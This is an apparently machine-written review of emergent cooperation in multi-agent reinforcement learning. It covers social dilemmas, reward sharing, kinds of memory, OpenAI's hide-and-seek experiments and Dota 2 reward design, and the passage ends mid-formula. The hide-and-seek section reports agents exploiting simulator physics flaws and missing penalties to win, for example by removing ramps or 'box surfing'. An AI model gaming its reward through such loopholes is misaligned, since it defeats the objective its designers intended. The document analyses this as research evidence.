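# Emergent cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning: designed rewards, instability and episodic memory

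## Learning agents, social dilemmas and kinds of memory

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, called an *agent*, observes, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Researchers have reported that such agents can divide labour, build shelters, return favours and look after a common resource, although nobody programmed these behaviours. This is usually called emergent cooperation.

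Designers choose the rewards and build the environments, so it is often hard to tell how much of the "emergent" cooperation the agents found themselves and how much came from those choices. Agents that cooperate under one set of conditions also often stop when the conditions change. One proposed explanation is that they keep no memory of past encounters.

### How a single agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its probability of taking each action in each state. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) explains that the policy often starts as a random assignment of actions to states, which a learning algorithm then revises using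 the rewards as feedback. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the algorithm revises it by changing the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it maps observations to actions.

A reward grades an outcome without naming the right action. In chess, to take an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, all at the very end, and only experience over many games can show which moves deserved the credit. A move that pays nothing now may lead to a position that pays later. For this reason the agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of its rewards over an *episode*, which is one play of the game from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less:

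$$u = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 0.1% as much if $\gamma = 0.5$.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give two equivalent readings of the discount factor $\gamma$. It can be the weight the agent gives to future rewards or the probability that the process continues after each step. For example, a Mars rover whose battery fails with probability 0.05 after each move has a discount factor of 0.95. On either reading, an agent with a low $\gamma$ has little reason to return a favour, because any reward for doing so comes later.

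### What changes when the others learn too

Once several agents share an environment, the next state and everyone's rewards depend on what all of them do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for how this looks to one of them. With just two agents in the game it comes down to

$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, x) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid o)\, P(s' \mid s, x, y)$$

The left side is the probability that the first agent ends up in state $s'$ after taking action $x$ in state $s$. The right side sums over every action $y$ available to the second agent, weighting each by its probability under that agent's policy $\pi$, given the agent's observation $o$. The rules of the game, $P$, stay fixed, but $\tilde{P}$ keeps changing for the first agent because the second agent's policy $\pi$ changes as that agent learns.

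In rock-paper-scissors, if one agent always plays rock, its opponent does best to learn paper. Once the first agent adjusts, paper is no longer the best response, even though the rules haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy doesn't. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*, or the moving target problem. It undermines the usual mathematical guarantees that a learner will settle on a good policy. The convergence results that Albrecht and colleagues cited in 2024 held only in restricted settings, two of them only for games with two agents and two actions each.

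Credit also becomes harder to assign. Suppose two agents receive the same reward whenever either picks up a resource. One walks away from a resource it has seen just as the other collects one elsewhere. Both get +1, so training strengthens the first agent's tendency to walk away.

Much of the research uses *self-play*, in which agents train against current or past copies of themselves. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that the term is also used more loosely for agents that merely run the same learning algorithm. Self-play is convenient because one learner supplies all the players, but it gives the agent no experience with other kinds of agents.

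What agents can gain from one another depends on how their rewards relate. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cooperative settings, where all agents receive one common reward, competitive settings, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and mixed-motive settings, where each agent has its own reward and interests partly conflict. A *co-player* is any other agent in the same game, whether teammate, rival or neither. The hard questions about cooperation come up mostly in mixed-motive games, because agents with a common reward gain nothing by not cooperating.

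### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story that DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* retells. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so two self-interested suspects each serve two years, when they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

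Experiments replace the prison terms with rewards. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) uses the payoffs below. Each cell lists the agent's own reward first and the co-player's second.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the co-player's by 4, whatever the co-player does. Against a cooperator, an agent that cooperates gets 2 instead of 4, and the co-player gets 2 instead of −2. Against a defector, it gets −2 instead of 0, and the co-player gets 4 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore always better for the agent in a single round, but both agents do better if they both cooperate (2 each) than if they both defect (0 each).

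A *social dilemma* is a situation like this, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines the conditions using four payoffs: $R$ (reward) for mutual cooperation, $P$ (punishment) for mutual defection, $T$ (temptation) for a lone defector and $S$ (sucker) for a lone cooperator. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection ($R > P$), being exploited ($R > S$) and taking turns exploiting each other ($2R > T + S$, here $4 > 2$). Agents must also have a reason to defect, either greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt, where hunting big game succeeds only if the partner joins in, has only fear.

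### From one round to many, and from choices to behaviour

In a *repeated game*, the same agents play the same game round after round, and a policy may depend on what happened earlier. A famous example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Baker ends each training game with probability 0.1 after every round, which is equivalent to an endless game with a discount factor of 0.9. The average game then lasts ten rounds, so each agent receives an average total reward of 20 if both always cooperate and 0 if both always defect.

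In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. In a game of known length, the only equilibrium is defection throughout, but an open-ended game also has cooperative equilibria if agents give enough weight to future rewards. Learning agents may not find them. Baker, citing earlier work, reports that an agent trained against a fixed tit-for-tat policy learns to cooperate, while two agents that learn against each other often end in mutual defection.

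Even in a repeated game, cooperating in each round is a single action. In real situations, it usually takes a series of actions, chosen with only a partial view of what others are doing. A *sequential social dilemma* is a social dilemma in which cooperating or defecting takes such a series of actions. Leibo and colleagues studied these dilemmas in two games. In the first, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid, each apple worth 1. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from play for a while. The hits themselves earn nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

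To show that a game like this is a social dilemma, researchers need to reduce thousands of small movements to a payoff table with four cells. Leibo and colleagues first choose a measure of behaviour, in this case how often an agent fires. They class policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting. They then play members of the two groups against each other, enter the average returns in the table, and check whether these satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma. For Gathering, they took the peaceful policies from training runs where apples were plentiful or conflict did little harm, and the aggressive ones from runs where apples were scarce and conflict did more harm. The resulting table was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

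The same was true of the table for their other game, Wolfpack, in which two hunters both earn a reward if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. According to DeepMind's summary, agents able to carry out more complex strategies became more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The four numbers in the table evidently do not determine what agents will learn. The method also has a weakness, because the researchers choose the measure and the thresholds, and policies that fall between the thresholds are neither cooperative nor defecting.

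*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the definition for larger groups, based on the number of cooperators. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Defecting must also bring a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. Two of the paper's games recur throughout this research. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, so greedy picking leaves the field permanently bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and those who stay behind eat the apples.

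### Three things "hard-coded" can mean

Critics of claims that cooperation emerged often say that the designers hard-coded it. This criticism can mean three different things, each requiring different evidence.

The simplest is a scripted rule of action. A program that runs tit-for-tat reciprocates because its programmer wrote that rule, so its reciprocity is not emergent, and researchers in this field do not claim that it is. Scripts are useful mostly as fixed opponents in tests.

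A designer can instead leave the actions open and pay for the behaviour through a reward term. One such method, which Guo and colleagues include among their baselines, is reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and the rest goes to its co-players in equal parts, so that in a game of $n$ agents, agent $i$ trains on

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating changes the agent's own payoff by −2 and the co-player's by +4. Its effect on $U_i$ is therefore $-2s + 4(1-s)$, or $4 - 6s$, which is positive whenever $s$ is below two thirds. An agent that keeps 80% of its reward still does best to defect. One that keeps 57%, another setting that Guo and colleagues use for a two-player game, does best to cooperate every time, even against a defector. This agent no longer faces a dilemma, and its apparent generosity is ordinary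 maximisation of a modified reward. The agents still had to discover how to cooperate, which is difficult in Clean Up, but the designer had already determined whether cooperating was in their interest.

The remaining possibility is an environment whose rules leave few winning strategies. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging task on an 11-by-11 grid with two agents of skill level 1 and two items, one of level 1 and one of level 2. An agent can lift the level-1 item alone, but both agents must stand beside the level-2 item and try at once to lift it. After training, one agent goes straight to the level-2 item and waits there while the other collects the level-1 item and then joins it. They trained the task in two quite different ways, once with a single learner controlling both agents and once with two separate learners, and both arrived at the same 13-step solution. The environment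 had, in effect, one good solution, so the agents' behaviour need not reflect patience or division of labour.

By comparison, in Coop Mining, another *SocialJax* game, mining gold takes a group, but an agent can also dig iron alone for +1 a piece. Its rules reward joint work without requiring it, so they determine less of the outcome. An environment can hard-code cooperation to different degrees, and an experiment can combine this with a reward term.

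### Where an agent can keep the past

"Memory" is used even more loosely. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, complain that some researchers use it for handling recent observations, some for recalling things no longer in view, and some for adapting to new environments. They define long-term memory as recall from beyond the stretch of steps the agent can process at once, but within a single episode. This definition can easily mislead readers, because an agent with excellent long-term memory in that sense may start every new game with no trace of the last one. For the question of cooperation, it helps to ask where information about the past is stored, and there are four possibilities.

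*Trained weights* change slowly, over many episodes, and persist until further training changes them. They store dispositions, such as a tendency to retaliate, but seldom store particular events. They could make an agent favour one co-player over another only if that co-player appeared often in training and looked different from the rest.

*Recurrent state* is the running summary that some neural networks carry from step to step. It can hold specific facts, such as "the agent on my left defected twice", if the agent can tell the others apart. In three-player games, Baker gave every agent a random string of 16 numbers as a visible name tag. The tags were new in each episode, so agents could not use them to recognize an earlier defector in a later episode. Recurrent state would not have carried over the memory of a defection anyway, since researchers normally reset it when an episode ends.

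A *retrievable store*, or *episodic memory*, lets an agent recover what it learned after its recurrent state is wiped. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, built one for agents that play slot machines. Each episode offered ten levers, one of which paid out with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, and a cue identified the machine. At the end of the episode, the agent saved its recurrent state under that cue. When a similar cue appeared later, it retrieved the saved state and blended it into the current one. In one experiment, the cue was a handwritten character, drawn differently each time, and the agents wasted fewer pulls with each return to a character they had met before. Agents without the store did not improve in this way. The researchers froze the weights during this evaluation, so the gain cannot have come from further training.

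That is good evidence that a store can do something weights and recurrent state do not. It is not yet evidence about cooperation, because the experiment had no second agent in it, and a slot machine does not change its behaviour in response to how one treats it. To use the design on co-players, one would file memories under a co-player's identity in place of the machine's cue. (*Episodic control*, despite the name, is something else: a training method that stores the best returns reached from past situations and steers learning towards them.)

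The fourth kind of memory is a *record outside the agent* that others can read, such as a public tally of who defected on whom. Only this kind lets an agent find out about a co-player it has neither met nor watched.

| Where the past sits | Survives the end of an episode? | Can it tell one co-player from another? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Yes | Rarely: only co-players that recur in training and are recognisable |
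| Recurrent state | Normally no | Yes, within the episode, if co-players are recognisable |
| Retrievable store | Yes, until someone clears it | Yes, if it files memories by co-player |
| Outside record | Yes, while someone maintains it | Yes, if names stay the same, and even for strangers |

The same division applies to agents built on language models. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) distinguishes working memory, which ends with the session, from episodic memory of specific events (such as a user asking about Italian restaurants last week) and from the general knowledge in the model's weights. *History length* is the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides, and tit-for-tat needs only one.

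### How to test for reciprocity

Watching two agents cooperate with each other throughout a game doesn't show whether they are reciprocating or would cooperate with anyone. Baker therefore tests the trained agent against two scripted co-players, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and counts how often the agent defects against each. These games last exactly ten rounds and use the ordinary selfish payoffs, even if the agent trained on shared ones.

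An unconditional cooperator never defects against either script, and an unconditional defector defects 10 times against each, so the difference is 0 for both. Tit-for-tat scores 9 because it never defects against the cooperator, and against the defector it loses the first round and retaliates in the other nine. In one set of experiments, Baker calls a policy reciprocal if the difference is at least 1. This is a low threshold. An agent could meet it while letting a persistent defector exploit it in nine rounds out of ten, so the size of the difference matters more than the label.

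This is a test of *direct reciprocity*, which means treating a co-player according to how it has treated you. It requires little memory, since Baker's agents see both players' last actions as part of each observation. *Indirect reciprocity* means treating a co-player according to how it has treated others. Baker tests it with three agents that take turns playing the Prisoner's Dilemma while everyone watches. He replaces one agent with a script that habitually cooperates or habitually defects, has the tested agent only watch until the last round, and then has it play against the script for the first time. If the tested agent defects more often against the defecting script than against the cooperating one, it must be using what it saw.

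A harder version tests whether a reputation lasts. The agent plays a few rounds with another trained agent, and that partner then plays against an agent that always defects. The first agent then meets both. It should cooperate with its old partner, even if that partner has been defecting in self-defence, and defect against the agent that always defects.

### Four views of where cooperation comes from

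One view is that competition is enough to produce cooperation, since agents under pressure from capable rivals, as in the hide-and-seek experiments, will discover teamwork and tools without being rewarded for cooperating. Another is that agents help each other because a designer made their rewards depend on each other's success. A third is that self-interested agents would sustain cooperation if they could remember whom they had dealt with and how it went. A fourth is that the learning rule is the problem, because agents that treat one another as part of a shifting environment will slide into mutual defection however much they remember.

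## The view that competition produces cooperation and tool use

The case for this view begins with the limits of learning without other agents. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, describe a solitary game on a 19 by 19 grid, where the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, and every good strategy gives the opponent a reason to look for a better one. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues call the series of challenges that results an *autocurriculum*. Nobody has to design the next task, because each agent's progress makes the game harder for the others. They offered this as a hypothesis that holds only under certain conditions,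 and they counted both cooperation and competition as causes of autocurricula.

Later that year, researchers at OpenAI published what became a standard example. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents learned to build shelters, climb over walls and use tactics that nobody on the project had foreseen. (Bowen Baker, the lead author, went on to write the 2020 study of reciprocity described above.)

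### The game

Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. The arena also held two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. An episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. At each later step, every hider received a reward of +1 if all the hiders were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any seeker could see a hider. Every seeker received the opposite reward. An agent that strayed outside an 18-metre square received −10.

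Agents could move, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent could observe the positions and velocities of other agents and objects only if they were within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocked its line of sight. Its input also included readings from 30 range sensors around its body, each agent's team and the preparation time left.

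The policy network included an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, so each agent had a recurrent state. All hiders and seekers shared the same weights, but each acted on its own observations. They trained by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can change in one update. A second network, the *value function*, provided the expectation by predicting an agent's future return. During training, it saw the whole arena, including what was hidden from the agents. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for about 82% as much as an immediate one, and later rewards could reinforce work done in the preparation phase.

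### Six stages

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts. During the preparation phase, they pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them, so chasing no longer worked.

After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. Ramps had been in the arena from the first game, but seekers had little use for them until there were forts to enter. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything.

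Baker and colleagues expected the progression to stop at this fourth stage, but after about 380 million episodes the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was standing on the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. The hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter, a defence that appeared after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. This only partly worked because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

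The same experiment produced cruder exploits, several of which the technology publisher Packt listed from OpenAI's announcement. Some hiders removed ramps from the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and kept running. These exploits are good evidence that nobody scripted the behaviour. They also show how a designer's idea of proper play gets into the reward, because the 10-point penalty exists to keep agents inside the arena.

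Competition also did better than rewarding agents for reaching states they had rarely visited. Agents trained with this reward moved boxes a lot when the researchers defined the state as only the boxes' positions, but much less when it included everything an agent observed. The researchers therefore had to decide in advance which features of the world were interesting, which they did not have to do with hide-and-seek.

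### How much teamwork there was

When building a shelter, hiders often brought one box each. Once they were defending against surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues interpreted this as division of labour.

The numbers are fairly weak evidence of cooperation, because three hiders that ignored one another would probably also lock more boxes than one. On average, each hider in the team of three locked less than half as many boxes as the hider working alone, although a shortage of boxes may explain part of this drop. Individual games are stronger evidence. In a simpler arena with a single room in one corner, one hider pulled the ramp into the room while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate, and they then blocked the doors.

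### What the stages depended on

Baker and colleagues reran the training with less and less variety in the arena:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
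| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

The second and third rows matter most for the question of cooperation. All six stages still appeared with one agent per team, when agents had no teammates to cooperate with. The arms race in tools therefore did not require teamwork, so the tool use is not evidence that competition produces teamwork.

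Removing the walls impaired learning far more. Single hiders then learned only to run away, in some runs using a box as a movable shield, while teams of up to three still reached stage four. This is probably because a lone hider can close off a corner with two boxes if there is a wall to build against, but cannot fetch enough boxes for a free-standing fort in 96 steps.

The amount of computation also mattered. The default run needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, the fourth stage (somewhat more than the rounded counts above suggest), or 31.7 billion steps over 34 hours. Each update used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch barely changed the number of episodes needed. According to OpenAI's announcement, runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of episodes, though longer runs might have.

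Restricting the value function to what an agent could see had a similar effect. With the same amount of computing, these runs never got past ramp use, the third stage. The agents that got further competed on their own observations but learned with the help of information that no player had. Smaller design choices, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team, could also greatly increase the experience required.

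Further experiments changed what the agents were competing for. In one variant, food appeared in the centre of the arena, and hiders could eat it only while all of them were hidden. They learned to build their forts around the food. In a harder variant, each piece of food vanished when a hider reached it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so a fort had to enclose the whole square to be fully useful. Hiders learned this in about 15 billion steps when the square's sides were a sixth of the arena's, and in 45 billion when they were a fifth. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, even though a fort around the whole square would have earned more reward.

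In another game, the reward did not depend on hiding. Seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 pieces of food they collected, hiders lost the same amount, and the seekers could not move for the first 100 of 200 steps. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance, then quickly brought up a box without blocking the other two's way out. This is probably the most impressive teamwork in the study, but it was possible only because the seekers could not move at first.

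### What the agents found and what they were given

Baker and colleagues stress that agents were rewarded only for seeing opponents or staying unseen, not for touching objects, exploring or building. This is a good argument that competition produced the tool use, since OpenAI did not reward forts or ramps and did not know that the environment supported some of the strategies its agents found. However, the designers provided boxes that lock, locks that opponents cannot open, and a head start for the hiders. According to Quanta Magazine, they also expected agents to build forts. They had not thought of box surfing, although their movement rules made it possible.

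The same reply does not work for cooperation, because the agents were rewarded for it. A hider that shuts itself in a fort and leaves a teammate outside receives −1 for every step in which a seeker sees the teammate, just as if the seeker had seen the hider itself. Teammates therefore did not face a social dilemma. As the paper explains, with team-based rewards "agents are required to collaborate in order to succeed".

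The agents had to work out how to collaborate, and the corner trap shows that this could be difficult. But none of the paper's ablations tested whether pressure from rivals is enough to make self-interested agents help each other. Such a test would reward each hider only for its own concealment and check whether the hiders still built shared forts.

### Whether the skills carried over

Some researchers doubted from the start that the result meant much outside the game. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in it after earlier successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether the goal of such work is to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to enable them to solve unfamiliar problems, as animals can.

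Baker and colleagues had tested something close to Toussaint's question. They further trained their agents on each of five new single-agent tasks in the same physical world, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents previously trained to seek out rare states.

Three of the tasks concerned memory and navigation. In Lock and Return, the agent had to find a box, lock it and return to its starting point. In Sequential Lock, it had to work out the correct order for locking four boxes and keep track of which it had already visited. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on these two tasks. The third, Object Counting, tested whether an agent's recurrent state still held the number of boxes that had disappeared behind a wall on each side. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse on it than the agents trained to explore.

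The other two tasks involved building. The hide-and-seek agents were slightly better than agents starting from nothing at moving boxes to marked sites. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly and ended at the same level, although the task seems similar to what they had done in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused. Consistent with this, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages.

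The memory results were also mixed. Performance on Lock and Return rose with every stage, and agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first. Performance on Object Counting was highest in the first stage and then declined. All of these tests measure memory for places and objects within a single episode. Agents had little reason in hide-and-seek to remember how a particular co-player had behaved, since they could see who was on which team and teammates always had the same interests.

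### What later work has added

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) restates the hope behind this research that an autocurriculum can, in theory, allow unbounded innovation, limited only by the environment's strategy space and the agents' capacity to learn. The strategy space was already a tight limit in hide-and-seek, where Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that more than six stages would appear without changes to the environment. Much later work has therefore focused on supplying more varied tasks and choosing among them.

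Agents can learn some of these skills without a competing learner. In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021), a seeker learned to use a ramp against a hider that never moved. An algorithm chose practice tasks of suitable difficulty, and the seeker succeeded 99.7% of the time after 25 million steps. But somebody had to choose ramp use as the skill to practise, and the hide-and-seek agents had already shown that it was worth learning.

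Choosing tasks can also speed up learning through competition. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, restarted games from positions where the agents were still improving quickly or their predictions were uncertain. They illustrate the advantage with a game of $n$ rock-paper-scissors rounds, in which the first player scores only by winning every round. Random play achieves this once in $3^n$ attempts on average, so the experience needed grows exponentially with $n$. If training starts from the last round and works backwards, the experience needed grows only in proportion to $n$. In the simpler one-room version of hide-and-seek, their method produced all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

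Simulation has also become much faster. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, ran a version of the hide-and-seek environment at 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, simulating the 31.7 billion steps needed to reach ramp defence would take less than five hours, excluding learning time.

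DeepMind tried a much wider range of games in XLand, a 3D world whose games run from fully competitive to fully cooperative (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Each player has its own goal, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, and cannot see the others' goals. The training system kept adjusting each agent's practice tasks according to how well the agent was doing. When the researchers switched this adjustment off, performance on the agents' weaker tasks fell by about 65%, so strong opponents alone were not enough.

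The resulting agents could play hide-and-seek without having trained on it. One agent, placed in a world with no ramp to the upper floor, threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge. It then froze the slab in place and walked up. How much of this was luck is unclear, and Stooke and colleagues leave open whether the agent was searching for a way up or just moving objects around. The agents failed at tasks that needed several ramps, but their skills transferred better than those of agents trained on hide-and-seek. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task raised their rewards by 340% on average, while agents trained from scratch for the same time usually earned nothing.

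Agents trained in XLand also showed some cooperation without a team reward. In a version of Chicken, where each agent can cooperate or try to dominate, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on, but tended to dominate versions with much less training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation requires two capable partners. These results support the view better than anything in hide-and-seek, because each agent had its own goal. But the training had included cooperative games, so the cooperation cannot be attributed to competition alone, and an agent's own copy is unusually easy for it to predict.

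Agents can also make little progress in a rich world. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) put agents in a large world of exploration, crafting and combat, where those trained with a standard multi-agent method earned less than 15% of the available reward. In a cooperative version, agents learned to trade, with a miner giving stone to a warrior who made a sword, but the designers had assigned those roles, made the trade necessary for the sword and shared every reward among the team.

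More recently, researchers have used AI models to choose training tasks. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) gave a model videos of agents playing StarCraft battles and had it recommend what they should practise next. One team had won no games, but the videos showed that it kept gaining an advantage in numbers and then wasting it. The model therefore kept the team on the same task, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%.

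Language models now train through competition too. *SPIRAL* (2025) had them play three text games against improving versions of themselves and found gains in general reasoning. *Stratagem* (2026) raises the problem that ordinary self-play tends to teach tricks specific to the game, as the hide-and-seek transfer tests also suggested. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) responded by having a language model write new games, producing 29 families of them. A small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it learned from a larger model's games, and to 64.9 after it also played against itself. With the same amount of training data from *SPIRAL*'s three games, it scored 60.6 before any self-play of its own, so the extra variety added about two points. All these games are two-player and zero-sum, so the models had no partner to cooperate with.

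## The view that designers put the cooperation into the reward

In hide-and-seek, every hider lost reward when a seeker could see any of them, so protecting a teammate was in each hider's own interest. On this view, most reported cooperation between learning agents likewise comes from the rewards their designers chose. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) notes that self-interested learners typically end up defecting in social dilemmas. Most of the reported successes came after researchers changed what the agents were rewarded for.

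### How sharing rewards removes the dilemma

With two agents, the reward exchange described earlier trains each agent on a mixture of its own payoff and its co-player's. With a weight $w$ on the co-player's, this is

$$U = (1-w)\,r_{\text{own}} + w\,r_{\text{other}}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, the agent's rewards then depend on $w$ as follows:

| Weight on the co-player | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
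|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any $w$ | 2 | $6w - 2$ | $4 - 6w$ | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At $w = 1/3$, where the agent keeps two thirds of its own reward, it does equally well by cooperating or defecting. Above $w = 1/3$, cooperating is always better. More generally, if cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by $c$ and raises the co-player's by $b$, the threshold is $c/(b+c)$.

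Greed and fear disappear at the same value of $w$. Above it, the agents have no dilemma to solve because the designer has removed it. Two agents that cooperate at $w = 0.5$ might well defect at $w = 0$. Baker's 2020 study randomised reward sharing during training and, for this reason, removed it for testing.

### Conflict and cooperation from the same learner

Designers can also determine how agents treat each other without explicitly sharing rewards between them. Leibo and colleagues trained the same kind of learner in many versions of Gathering, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long the beam removed an agent from play. After 40 million steps, agents fired much more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time.

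In the hunting game Wolfpack, raising the bonus for a joint capture or increasing the distance within which a capture counted as joint led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to hunt together in two ways. Sometimes they met and then chased the prey as a pair, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other. The designers rewarded joint captures but did not specify either method.

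Besides rewards, the size of an agent's neural network influenced its behaviour. Agents with larger networks became more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that a larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt takes more skill than hunting alone.

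In both of these games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more readily, which one would not expect from the theory of repeated games. In Gathering, this is probably because firing benefits an agent only later, when it has the apples to itself. If apples were abundant enough, even patient agents left each other alone, since one agent could not pick them all.

### Team spirit in Dota 2

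The best-known use of reward sharing is in OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games.

A game lasts about 20,000 steps, so a reward for winning alone gives little guidance about any one move. The researchers therefore added rewards for things that players generally consider good. Winning was worth 5 points to every hero, and destroying a barracks was worth 6. Other rewards went only to the hero concerned, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold gained and −1 for dying. A parameter called *team spirit*, written $\tau$, then determined how much of these rewards the heroes shared:

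$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

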